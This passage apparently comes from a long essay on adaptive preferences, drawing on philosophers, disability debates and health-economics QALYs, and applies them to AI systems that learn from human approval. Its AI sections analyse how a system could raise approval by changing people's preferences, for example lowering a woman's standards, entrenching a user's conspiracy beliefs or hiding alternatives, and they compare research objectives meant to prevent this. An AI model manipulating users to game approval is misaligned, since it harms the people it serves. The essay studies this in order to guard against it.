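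Terlazzo makes a different objection, that content tests can be disrespectful in two ways. First, a government might force people to live by its list of central goods. This would deny them what Terlazzo calls primary recognition respect, which means treating them as people for whom it matters to live by their own convictions. Nussbaum avoids this by letting people decline what a government offers. Second, the government might still refuse to recognise any value in the lives of people who reject something on the list. This would deny them secondary recognition respect, which Terlazzo argues is missing from Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences.

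A learner could show the same disrespect without interfering with anyone. Suppose a woman has chosen a life of prayer and poverty. The learner never pressures her to live differently, but it records her contentment as an error and ignores her convictions when estimating what people value.

### Tests that combine process and content

Terlazzo's own proposal is meant to keep what is useful in a content test by judging the value of a person's options, without ruling out any way of life they might choose. A preference passes if it has survived reflection while the person had genuinely valuable alternatives. For example, a woman's preference for staying on the family farm passes if she could have gone to university and thought about it, but not if she never had another option.

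Unlike Khader, Terlazzo requires that the person actually had these alternatives, not just that they would have chosen the same thing if they'd had them. A learner therefore doesn't have to predict what someone would have chosen with more options, but almost nobody who grew up with few options can meet this requirement, including people who would have chosen the same life anyway.

A more cautious test would distrust a preference only if it damages the person's basic flourishing and they had no alternative they could seriously consider. The farmer with no other option would then pass, so long as she had a decent life. But somebody still has to decide which alternatives count. Suppose a man with depression doesn't want treatment. If only valuable alternatives count, others may question his preference whenever they think his options were poor. If any alternative he takes seriously counts, they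 should leave him alone once he has considered one, even if they think all his options were bad. The second version respects him more but is less useful for identifying people who need support.

### In defence of adapting

In 2009, Bruckner proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however they acquired it. Amy would pass this test, which Breakey discusses, because she knows why she plays tennis and is glad that she does. The fox would have more trouble, since he has no evidence that the grapes are sour. He might still endorse his lack of interest in grapes if he had a better reason for it, such as wanting to spend his time on something else.

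Breakey adds that most people would have a reason of this kind, because they want to be happy and desires they can't satisfy get in the way. Such desires lead to disappointment and are often unpleasant to have. They make people anxious about things outside their control and use up time and effort that could go towards other goals. Giving them up can even make a person freer. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus warned that if you want something only another person can give you, that person becomes your master.

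This is a good reason for a learner not to treat contentment as a symptom. But Bruckner's test depends heavily on what the person knows when they reflect. A brainwashed person might examine their new preference and endorse it because they could no longer take any alternative seriously. Breakey gives an example from Epictetus of girls who find from the age of 14 that men value them only for giving pleasure, and come to place all their hopes in their appearance. They have adapted to what looks like their best chance of happiness without knowing of others. Breakey expects that better-informed women would not endorse the change. Giving people all the relevant information before they reflect would help, but nobody could absorb it all, and Bruckner agrees that requiring it would be too demanding. He leaves open what kind of reflection is enough.

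Even when a preference passes, Breakey would trust it for only some purposes. It gives other people a reason to respect what the person consents to or refuses, but it is a poor basis for deciding what opportunities others should have. If the woman who couldn't find a job has sincerely stopped wanting one, nobody should push her into work. But her contentment is no reason to cancel a training scheme that her daughters might use. A learner that combines data from many people could wrongly treat the contentment of women who had no choice as evidence about what women in general want.

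### Disabled people's reports about their lives

The dispute has practical consequences for disabled people, who often report better lives than outsiders expect. In *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, Crawley (2022) contrasts the bad-difference view, roughly that disability makes a person worse off, with the mere-difference view that it doesn't. Crawley notes that supporters of the bad-difference view have rarely stated it carefully, and that they need to specify how disability is supposed to lower well-being and how likely it is to do so.

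The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, a leading defender of the mere-difference view, argues in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) that disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature of a person, although it may still be a harm in a restricted sense. She also opposes treating disabled people's satisfaction as an adaptive preference. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes her warning against relying on common sense here. She notes that most people today may find it obvious that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, but most people in the 1950s found it equally obvious that being gay was worse than being straight.

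The main danger in dismissing adapted contentment is circular reasoning. Suppose a man says that his life as a wheelchair user is going well, and an observer replies that he has merely adapted, because life in a wheelchair is obviously bad. The observer cannot then cite his adaptation as evidence that life in a wheelchair is bad, because they assumed that from the start. They need other evidence. A learner that discounted the satisfaction of disabled people would build the same assumption into its inferences about them.

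Other evidence is mixed. The colostomy patients still wanted a cure although their moods were good, so the condition presumably mattered to them. But that doesn't show that their lives were bad or that their enjoyment was a mistake. The effect of a disability also depends on a person's goals. Losing the use of their legs would probably disrupt a professional footballer's life more than a novelist's.

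Begon's *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) separates two things people can mean by calling a preference adaptive. One is that the preference is irrational and a poor guide to what is good for the person. The other is only that it is a poor guide to what society owes them. The wheelchair user may be right that his life is going well and still be entitled to a ramp at the library, even though he has learned to do without one. A learner could account for both by estimating how well he is doing separately from what he should be offered.

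### Whether adaptation is the problem

If we trust some adapted preferences and distrust others, perhaps adaptation isn't what makes any of them suspect. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the usual examples are objectionable, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He doesn't say whether the examples are objectionable.

To see the appeal of this view, imagine two women who eat the same inadequate meals and feel equally content. One used to want more and gave up, while the other has never been interested in food. If malnutrition is what worries us, we should worry about both because their meals are inadequate, although only one has adapted. We needn't worry about a third woman who gave up wanting caviar but eats well, even though she has adapted too.

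Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some adaptive preferences do share a distinctive error in reasoning. When people compare options, they judge each one by several criteria and then combine these judgements into an overall one. An option's unavailability can properly affect the overall judgement, because there is often little point in pursuing what one cannot get. But it is no reason to change one's view of what the option is like or of which criteria matter most.

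Eftekhari gives the example of a driver who has a long commute and therefore cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than its interior. Some invented scores show where the error would lie. Suppose the efficient car scores 9 for fuel and 4 for its interior, while the elegant car scores 5 and 8. If fuel counts double, the totals are

efficient car: 2 × 9 + 4 = 22

elegant car: 2 × 5 + 8 = 18.

The efficient car then sells out, and the driver sensibly buys the elegant one. But suppose he also decides that interiors matter twice as much as fuel. The efficient car now scores 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 and the elegant one 5 + 2 × 8 = 21, so he thinks he got the better car. His commute is as long as before, so the efficient car selling out gives him no reason to care less about fuel. The fox makes a similar error about a quality of the grapes, because being out of reach doesn't make them sour.

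This explains how adaptation can be a fault in its own right, and why the child who stops wanting to fly doesn't have that fault: the child can still think flying would be wonderful. But it answers only part of Dorsey's challenge. The error explains why a preference is irrational, while Sen and Nussbaum worry mainly about hunger, abuse and missing schools, and a labourer could reason perfectly and still be underfed. The test also barely applies to hedonic adaptation, because someone whose grief fades has not reasoned their way to any conclusion.

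Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person when judged from one point in their life and bad when judged from another, because some experiences transform what people care about. For example, a girl of 16 might have to leave school to look after her younger brothers. By 40 she may have built her life around her family and her village, and care about little else. That life may now be better for her than the career she might have had, which would no longer mean much to her. But at 16 she might still have been better off with an experience that transformed her differently, such as staying at school. Terlazzo argues that both judgements can be correct on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

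Under her argument, a learner could respect the contentment of the woman of 40 without concluding that other girls should leave school. Nor could it justify a change by pointing to how pleased the person was afterwards. The woman would be worse off now if she gave up the life she has, but that doesn't show that what happened to her at 16 was good for her.

### Changing desires to fit the world

Terlazzo's girl had little choice about how her desires would change, but people sometimes can choose. On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, which they can achieve by changing the world or by changing what they want. Dorsey and Chris Heathwood disagree about whether the two ways are equally good. Heathwood (2024) examines an example from Dorsey's book *A Theory of Prudence*.

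Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests she needs, or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, but he accepts that she would be just as well off either way, since after the pill she would value being a pilot as much as she would otherwise have valued being an astronaut.

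Suppose each year in a job Faith wants is worth 10 to her, and she has 30 years left to work. On the standard view, which Heathwood defends, a person has reason to do whatever would bring them something good, and the better it is, the more reason they have. Becoming an astronaut and taking the pill to be a contented pilot would each bring Faith 30 × 10 = 300, so she has equal reason to choose either. Dorsey objects that an act can't supply its own justification. Being a pilot would be good for Faith only because she had taken the pill, so that good can't be a reason to take the pill. As Heathwood reconstructs Dorsey's theory, an outcome counts only if the person wants it at some time whether or not they perform the act. Being an astronaut therefore counts for 300, and being a pilot counts for nothing.

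Heathwood suspects that Faith's story is persuasive because of features that shouldn't matter. People dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has had her ambition for years, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. He first changes the story so that a little more thought, instead of a pill, would lead Faith to prefer being a pilot, without giving her any new information. It seems odd to say that thinking for longer would be a mistake.

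Heathwood then gives a case without the other features. A man called Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. On the theory that Heathwood attributes to Dorsey, Riesen should choose white immediately. Heathwood thinks it plainly doesn't matter whether he does that or thinks longer and chooses grey.

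In the last case, Steven has severe depression and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't care now about the weather, or about whether he will like it in future.

| Choice | Standard view | Dorsey's view, as Heathwood reconstructs it |
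|---|---|---|
| Faith: become an astronaut, or take the pill and stay a pilot | Equally good | Become an astronaut |
| Riesen: choose white now, or think longer and choose grey | Equally good | Choose white now |
| Steven: Drug C or Drug W, in a cold city | Drug C | Liking the cold is no reason to take Drug C |

Steven's case is the hardest for Dorsey, because Drug C is so obviously the better choice. But Steven has no earlier preference to give up, and Riesen has only a slight one. Someone could accept Heathwood's verdicts on both cases and still think that Faith would lose something by abandoning an ambition that has shaped her life. Heathwood imagines a version of Faith who abandons it after thinking for longer, but she does so through her own thinking, which many people would regard as a better way to change one's mind than taking a pill.

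*The Desire Machine* tests Heathwood's view with an extreme case, minor brain surgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. All of their desires are satisfied, and they never again have a reason to change anything, so they sink into lethargy. Most people would think this a terrible life, but on a simple desire-satisfaction theory it should be the best life possible. Judging a change by the desires people had beforehand would rule out the surgery, but it would also imply that almost nobody should have given up their childhood desires.

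*The Desire Machine* instead weights each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting. Suppose a man has four satisfied desires before the surgery, each with a weight of 0.9, and ten after it, each with a weight of 0.2. His total falls from 3.6 to 2, so he is worse off. What is fitting can vary between individuals. For example, it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner. But this approach gives up the idea that a person's good depends only on what they want. A learner that used it would need a standard for what is worth wanting, and it could not derive that standard from anyone's approval.

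### Whether reshaping someone is a failure

These disagreements matter for a system that raises approval by changing people. Suppose it could give a woman the larger home she wants, or make her sincerely want the small one she has. If Heathwood is right, the two could be equally good for her, so anyone who thought the second was a failure would need a reason other than her being worse off, for example that she never agreed to it or that other tenants will suffer if nobody demands better housing. If Dorsey is right, the second is a failure even if she ends up just as well off. On the view in *The Desire Machine*, it depends on whether a cramped home is worth wanting for someone like her.

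Heathwood's view is a weaker excuse for such a system than it may seem. He compares outcomes in which people want what they have for the rest of their lives. A system that merely lowers the woman's adaptation level gives her a pleasant feeling that fades, and she may still want a larger home just as much. Faith, Riesen and Steven also make their own choices. Even if the woman benefited equally from having her wishes changed, that would not give anyone permission to change them. An aversion to mind-altering pills may distort our judgement of what is good for Faith, but it is much more reasonable when a company decides who gets the pill and profits from the result.

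### Four cases

The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same people. Suppose that all four of the following feel content:

- The fox eats berries, which are enough to keep him healthy, and has convinced himself that the grapes are sour. He has no other food to choose from.
- A labourer has been poor and undernourished all his life, has never thought about living differently, and would want more food if he could rely on getting it.
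- A woman who lost the use of her legs as an adult has enough money, good friends and a job that she chose over several others. She remembers what walking was like.
- A retired runner gave up competing when her knees failed and now loves gardening. She knows that she would still be running if she could.

In the table, "trust" means only that the test gives no reason for distrust.

| Test | Fox | Labourer | Disabled woman | Retired runner | What a learner would need to know |
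|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colburn: does the preference depend on a hidden influence? | Distrust | Unclear | Trust | Trust | What caused the preference, and whether the person could accept that explanation |
| Khader: does it meet all three conditions? | Trust | Distrust | Trust | Trust | What basic flourishing requires, how the person lived when the preference formed, and what they would want in better conditions |
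| Terlazzo: did it survive reflection alongside valuable alternatives? | Distrust | Distrust | Trust | Trust | Which options the person had, how good these were, and whether the person considered them |
| Cautious mixed test: is it harmful, with no alternative the person could take seriously? | Trust | Distrust | Trust | Trust | The person's health and circumstances, and which options seemed real to them |
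| Bruckner: would the person endorse it on reflection? | Distrust | Unclear | Trust | Trust | What the person would conclude after reflecting, and how much to tell them first |
| Eftekhari: did unavailability change how the person judges the options? | Distrust | Trust | Trust | Trust | The person's reasons before and after the option became unavailable |

The tests differ most on the fox and the labourer. The fox fails the tests that examine his thinking, but he has lost only some grapes. The labourer has far more at stake, yet he passes Eftekhari's test because he never had a different view to revise. His result on Colburn's test is unclear because he may know that he has always lived this way. His result on Bruckner's depends on whether anyone tells him that his tiredness comes from hunger. For a learner designed mainly to avoid leaving people in serious need, Khader's test or the cautious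 mixed test looks most useful, provided people can agree on what basic flourishing involves.

The disabled woman passes every test as described, but some of these results could easily change. If the people who wrote the list of basic goods included walking, she would meet Khader's first condition for an adaptive preference. If her city also had few accessible jobs or buildings, she would meet the second. The verdict would then depend on a prediction of what she would want in a better city, and an observer who already thought her life was bad could easily predict that her preferences would change. This is a good reason to ask disabled people to help write the list, and to give her own account more weight than a stranger's guess.

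A learner could get some of the information in the last column by asking people or checking their health, but none of it from felt approval alone, because the labourer and the retired runner may feel exactly the same.

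## Ways to correct for adaptation and what each costs

Since felt approval is not enough, designers could change whose evaluations count, restrict what a system may do to people, or collect other evidence about how people are doing. A good remedy would stop the learner both from misreading people who have already adapted and from raising approval by changing people. Most proposed remedies do only one of these, and several also prevent useful help.

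### Judging by an earlier self

Carroll and colleagues describe an initial-reward objective, which scores every step by the evaluations the person had at the start:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + …

The idea is that if later changes in the person don't count, the system has nothing to gain by causing them.

This works well when only people's feelings adapt. The woman who was used to a life worth 8 felt the same whether the system raised her life to 14 or lowered her standard to 2. By her original standard, however, the better life scores 14 − 8 = 6 in every period, and lowering her standard scores 8 − 8 = 0. The same objective correctly ranks school above staying at home for the schoolgirl, although school makes her unhappy. By her original standard of 2, going to school scores 4 − 2 = 2 and staying at home scores 0. But the learner must predict how people's earlier selves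 would have judged later events, because it can no longer ask them.

But a person's evaluations at the start may already reflect adaptation that happened before the learner first observed them. If the fox had already stopped wanting grapes, a learner that followed his initial evaluations would leave him without any.

The objective can also cause lock-in, where a system keeps people as they were. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would convert him again. Regularly updating the system's record of what he wants might not help, because he will keep asking for the same thing if he never gets the chance to change. Carroll and colleagues also give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging them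 even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

They also imagine a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whatever task they do. One player cares only about delivering plates. A robot that judges everything by the player's initial tastes has a reason to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, in case they start to enjoy it.

The objective can also give a system a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until an AI assistant motivates him. He dislikes living as a poet and scores every step at −10, but the assistant still follows his original wish and encourages him to continue. After 20 steps, his own scores add up to −200, and the assistant counts this as a success. Derek hasn't adapted to his new life, so his unhappiness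 is good evidence that something is wrong, but the objective doesn't count it.

### Judging by the self a person would have become

To avoid lock-in, designers could use the evaluations that people would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts objective. At each step, it averages over the cognitive states the person might have been in by then, weighted by their probabilities:

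sum over θ of P(θ at step t, if the system does nothing) × R_θ(step t).

Suppose a girl left to herself has a 70 per cent chance of coming to love music and a 30 per cent chance of not caring about it. She would score a violin at 10 if she loved music and at 0 if she didn't care. The system then values the violin at 0.7 × 10 = 7. It gains nothing by persuading her to love music, but it can still allow for the chance that she will come to love it on her own.

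The learner needs an estimate of how people change when it doesn't influence them. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning one reward function for each group of people who share a cognitive state, then observing how people move between these states. This requires data on many different people and assumes that people in the same state would judge things similarly. The method would become harder to use if almost everyone used similar systems, because there would be few people left to observe who didn't use them.

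Even a perfect forecast would not correct for adaptation that would have happened anyway. A father who grew up in poverty may see no value in sending his daughters to school, and without the system he would probably go on thinking so. The learner would therefore count their schooling as worth nothing to him. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is inadequate when their existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. The objective also still favours making Derek a poet, because if left alone he would never find out that he dislikes being one.

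A stricter version adds up people's scores as they give them, but rules out any policy that would change how their evaluations develop compared with having no system. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. If a person's adaptation level counts as part of their cognitive state, even improving their life is ruled out, because getting used to the improvement would change how they evaluate things.

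### Choosing one self, or looking one step ahead

Designers could also choose one set of evaluations to use throughout, which Carroll and colleagues call the privileged objective. These might be the judgements a person would make if they were calm, unbiased and fully informed. A good choice could correct both problems, since the learner would ignore adapted contentment and gain nothing by producing more of it. But someone has to decide which evaluations deserve this authority, and nobody can observe what a person would judge if they were fully informed. The system might also satisfy the chosen evaluations by changing the person so that they no longer hold them, as the assistant does if it privileges the Derek who wants to be a poet.

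The myopic objective instead ignores everything after the next step. A system that used it would never take something from the woman so that it could please her by giving it back, because her immediate reaction would be bad. But if the system could lower her standard before she reacted, it would gain 6 immediately, as much as it would by improving her life. It also couldn't properly help with anything whose benefits come later, such as learning a language. It would misread people who had already adapted, because it would still take their present feelings at face value.

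### Acting only when no version of the person objects

Carroll and colleagues propose their own objective, ParetoUD. A policy must first be unambiguously desirable, meaning that it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of evaluations the person could reach. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better under some of those evaluations and worse under none. The system can therefore influence people when every version of them would welcome the result, or at least not mind it.

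The rule works well in the schoolgirl's case. By her old standard of 2, school scores 2 and home scores 0. By her new standard of 8, school scores −4 and home scores −6. She prefers school by 2 points on either standard, so the system may send her to school.

In Bob's case, however, the rule forbids everything except inaction. Suppose the system runs for H steps and shows him conspiracy theories in k of them. The original Bob scores this at

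10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k,

and the converted Bob scores it at

−100(H − k) + 100k = −100H + 200k.

The original Bob loses 110 points for every exposure, so he would rather have inaction than any policy that includes one. Over ten steps, the scores are as follows:

| Exposures | Original Bob's score | Converted Bob's score | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −1,000 | Yes |
| 1 | −10 | −800 | No |
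| 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 | No |

The converted Bob hates inaction, but he can't veto it, because the rule compares every policy with inaction and inaction is never worse than itself.

Most people would be glad to see Bob left alone, but Diana's scores are the same as his, so the rule also forbids her personal trainer from nudging her even once. A heavy drinker could likewise block every plan to help him stop if he rated each one below being left to drink. The rule therefore protects whatever people have adapted to, as long as some version of them prefers it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should consider whether to build a system at all if it has no clearly good actions available. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

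To apply the rule, the learner must know every set of evaluations that a person could come to have, including those that only manipulation would produce. If a system became persuasive enough to make the girl hate school, that version of her would gain a veto over sending her there, even if the system never intended to persuade her. Oddly, the rule would therefore allow a system to do less for people as it became more able to change them.

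### Limiting how far a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* treats some influence as unavoidable and proposes to limit it. Its bounded-influence rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with their expected preferences under a baseline policy. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the two at step t. A policy is permissible only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and

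Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

B limits the total influence over the whole period, and δ_max limits the influence at each step. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system's influence with a human tutor's.

δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any one time. A system could therefore move someone the full permitted distance in a single step. To limit speed, the formula would also need to cap the change from one step to the next.

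The budget also causes trouble, because an influence uses it up for as long as it lasts. Suppose that we measure distance by a person's adaptation level, and that the woman would otherwise have stayed at 8. The system either raises the quality of her life to 14 or lowers her standard to 2, as before:

| Period | Distance from baseline if her life improves | Distance from baseline if her standard falls |
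|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| Total so far | 12.75 | 11.25 |

With a budget of 12, the system could lower her standard, because its total influence would approach 12 without exceeding it, but it could not improve her life, because her adaptation to the improvement would take the total over 12 by the fourth period. A δ_max of 5 would prevent both. The limits can't separate help from manipulation here because they measure only how much a person changes. Leaving the adaptation level out of the measurement would allow the improvement, but designers would no longer detect a system that lowered people's standards.

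Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would stop it from convincing the fox that he could never reach the grapes when he could, or from giving the woman a false picture of how other people live. The rule covers false beliefs but not moral disagreements, so it can't settle whether her standard is too low. Another rule requires that people be able to endorse what happened when they look back from the end, but someone the system had successfully changed might endorse anything.

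The limits don't correct a misreading of someone who adapted before the system arrived. Tight limits may also prevent the system from helping that person to want more. *Constructive Alignment* leaves designers to choose B, δ_max, the baseline and the measure of distance.

### Giving people more options

A system could test whether someone's contentment depends on a lack of options by helping to provide the options and observing what happens. This puts Elster's test into practice. If a town's employers start hiring women, and a woman who had shown no interest in work applies for a job, she was probably uninterested before because no jobs were open to her.

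Kanwal and Tran similarly recommend that when a system is unsure what a person wants, it should prioritize preserving or expanding the person's power to shape their own future, instead of committing to a guess that may be wrong. Researchers call this power empowerment and often measure it by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If each of n actions reliably leads to a different outcome, the maximum is log₂ n bits. A woman who can choose between two jobs has 1 bit of empowerment, and a woman who can choose between four has 2 bits.

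This measure counts options regardless of their quality, so four dangerous jobs give the woman as much empowerment as four safe ones. Her beliefs also matter, since she may not apply for a job if she thinks that respectable women don't work. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that a system must account for how its actions affect people's beliefs and preferences, as well as their options.

If the woman doesn't apply, the learner still can't be sure why. The offer should stay open long enough for her to trust it. Some options, such as walking after a permanent spinal injury, can't be restored.

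Real options are expensive to provide, and they can make people unhappy, as school did for the girl. A system that maximised approval might therefore avoid offering them, just as the agent in the simulated career choice avoided asking its parents an unwelcome question. Designers would need to require the system to offer options, or let people decide whether it should. With such a requirement, offering options helps most with the problem of misreading people. It also makes it harder for a system to keep people content by hiding alternatives from them, which is one form of manipulation.

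### Measuring more than feelings

The labourer and the retired runner may feel the same, but a doctor could find that the labourer is undernourished. A learner could therefore combine felt approval with measures of health, nutrition, education and freedom. *Constructive Alignment* similarly includes both objective flourishing and preference satisfaction in its target, but says a system could only estimate this target imperfectly.

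Someone has to decide what to measure and how much each measure should count. Suppose that one man rates his life 8 out of 10 but scores only 3 for nutrition, while another rates his life 4 and scores 8 for nutrition. If the two measures count equally, their totals are

(8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 and (4 + 8) / 2 = 6,

so the undernourished man gets help first. If felt approval counts for three-quarters, the totals are

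0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.75 and 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5,

so the unhappy man gets help first. Neither man's feelings can show which weights are right.

Adding the measures together also gives the system a reason to change people's feelings. With equal weights, making the undernourished man 2 points happier raises his total by as much as improving his nutrition by 2 points, so the system will do whichever is easier. Designers could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of nutrition however content someone is, but the system might still change people's feelings once they reached that minimum.

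A list of measures can also give misleading results for people who live unusual lives. The fasting monk scores as low on nutrition as the labourer, but he doesn't need food aid. To tell them apart, the learner would have to know what options each man had, and that freedom is much harder to measure than weight. A list that included walking would also give the disabled woman a lower score, as a content test would.

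### Negotiating standards for how systems behave

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the final target. They propose standards for a good assistant and argue that the people affected by each kind of AI system should negotiate how it ought to behave. For example, driverless cars would follow the rules of the road, and assistants would avoid manipulating their users. A system would still learn each person's preferences, but would use them as information about how to meet the standards.

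Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people would agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on a single ranking of everything that could happen. Where people could not agree, designers might use the rules that people would have agreed to in a negotiation. If a system had little effect on anyone else, its users could follow their own standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that where systems could do serious harm, people would at least agree on minimum safety requirements.

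This remedy most directly addresses the risk that an assistant will change people's feelings. A rule against manipulation applies even when the manipulated person would be pleased with the result. The remedy does less to correct misreadings of feelings, because people can agree on how an assistant should behave without knowing what an individual's contentment means.

The negotiators may also have adapted. Like the wife who accepted a quarter of her household's food, people who expect little from public services might sincerely accept a poor standard for the systems that replace those services. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that those most at risk of harm may sometimes deserve extra weight, partly because they tend to know more about it. But if those people have lowered their expectations, giving them a greater say may not raise the standard.

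On one view, an agreement is fair only if everybody benefits compared with a fair starting position. A more demanding view requires that each person be offered a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. The second view would protect the wife better, since she could reasonably reject her share of food even if she never does. But someone must judge what is reasonable, and that again requires a view about how much food a person should have.

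### The precedent in health economics

Health services face a similar choice when they decide which treatments to fund. Economists compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by the value of the person's health. Full health has a value of 1, and a state no better than being dead has a value of 0. These values often come from the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of full health would be as good as, for example, ten years in a worse state. The colostomy patients would typically give up 18 months of ten years, so they valued their health at 8.5 / 10 = 0.85.

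Many researchers describe people's health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and anxiety or depression. A value set converts each description into a number. These numbers usually come from people other than the patients who describe their health. According to Sajjad, Versteegh and colleagues (2023), in *In search of a 'pan-European value set'*, national value sets reflect the preferences of the general population. The Dutch set used in *Patient versus general population health state valuations* came from 212 adults who rated health states on a visual scale. *Factors associated with health state valuations* reports that researchers interviewed 301 adults by video for Jordan's value set.

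Patients tend to value their own health more highly than the public values the same EQ-5D states. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014) call this a "near-universal finding" in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*. They also note that PHARMAC, New Zealand's medicines agency, uses the EQ-5D to assess treatments, so the choice between patient and public values affects real decisions.

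The size and even the direction of the gap between patients' and the public's values can depend on how researchers ask the question. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, describes a review and meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values to hypothetical states. When the researchers used the time trade-off, patients gave lower values than the public. Patients gave higher values when they judged their own health and the public judged a hypothetical state.

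Adaptation may explain why patients value their own health more highly than healthy people who imagine having the same illness, since healthy people usually don't allow for getting used to it. But patients may also know things about the illness that a short description leaves out, or use the scale differently. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) argue that measurement methods probably account for most of the differences between the two groups.

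Using the public's values can favour different treatments than using patients' values. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the public values life with a disability at 0.6 and the people who have the disability value it at 0.8. One treatment would cure the disability for a year, and another would give someone who has it an extra year of life. Each costs £10,000.

| Values used | QALYs from a cure | Cost per QALY | QALYs from an extra year | Cost per QALY |
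|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | £25,000 | 0.6 | £16,667 |
| Patients | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | £50,000 | 0.8 | £12,500 |

Patients' values make the cure look half as worthwhile, so a health service that relied on adapted patients' values might spend too little on cures and prevention. That is a reason to use the public's values instead. The public also pays for the service, and anyone might need it. But patients know what the condition is like, and healthy people can badly misjudge it, as they did the moods of people on dialysis. Using the public's values also makes it look less worthwhile to keep disabled people alive, which is hard to defend if their lives are going better than the public thinks.

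Using the public's values for cures and patients' values for extending life is inconsistent. If patients value a year with the disability at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.6, a cure adds 0.4 to a year already worth 0.8. A year of full health is then worth 1.2, when by definition it is worth 1. Researchers could instead teach the public about adaptation before asking them, but Loewenstein and Ubel's exercise of this kind did not significantly change people's time trade-offs.

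A learner could copy the usual practice and let the public judge outcomes to which an individual has adapted. This would help it recognise a colostomy patient's loss despite the patient's good mood, and would give it no reason to make that patient easier to please, so long as it could not influence the public too. But the learner would take on the public's prejudices about disability, and the method would work poorly where a whole population has adapted. If Sen is right that people in Bihar regard some treatable illnesses as natural, a survey of the public there might undervalue treating them.

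### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What the learner needs | Corrects misreading of adapted people? | Stops it from changing feelings? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial evaluations | A prediction of how the earlier self would judge later events | Only if it met them before their values adapted | Partly | Locks people in, and ignores later misery like Derek's |
| Natural shifts | A forecast of how people develop without the system | No, if they would have adapted anyway | Partly | Accepts the effects of existing deprivation |
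| Constrained influence | The same forecast, and policies that leave it unchanged | No | Yes, if the measure of influence includes feelings | Usually permits only inaction |
| Myopic objective | Only the person's next reaction | No | Only slower forms of influence | Rewards quick tricks and neglects slow benefits |
| Privileged evaluations | A choice of which evaluations have authority | Yes, if the choice is good | Mostly, if the choice is good | Nobody may be able to identify or agree on the right ones |
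| ParetoUD | Every set of evaluations the person could reach | Partly | Yes, unless every version approves | One objecting version can block useful help |
| Limits on influence | A baseline, a measure of distance, and values for B and δ_max | No | Partly | Can forbid more help than manipulation |
| More options | Real alternatives, and time for people to trust them | Often | Partly | Costly, sometimes impossible, and hard to interpret if nothing changes |
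| Independent measures | A list of what matters, with weights or minimums | Yes, for whatever is on the list | Partly | Misjudges unusual lives and misses what is not on the list |
| Negotiated standards | A fair agreement among the people affected | Partly | Yes, if the standards forbid it and the system obeys | The negotiators may have adapted too |
| Public valuations | A survey of people who mostly lack the condition | Often | Partly | Imports the public's mistakes about lives it has not lived |
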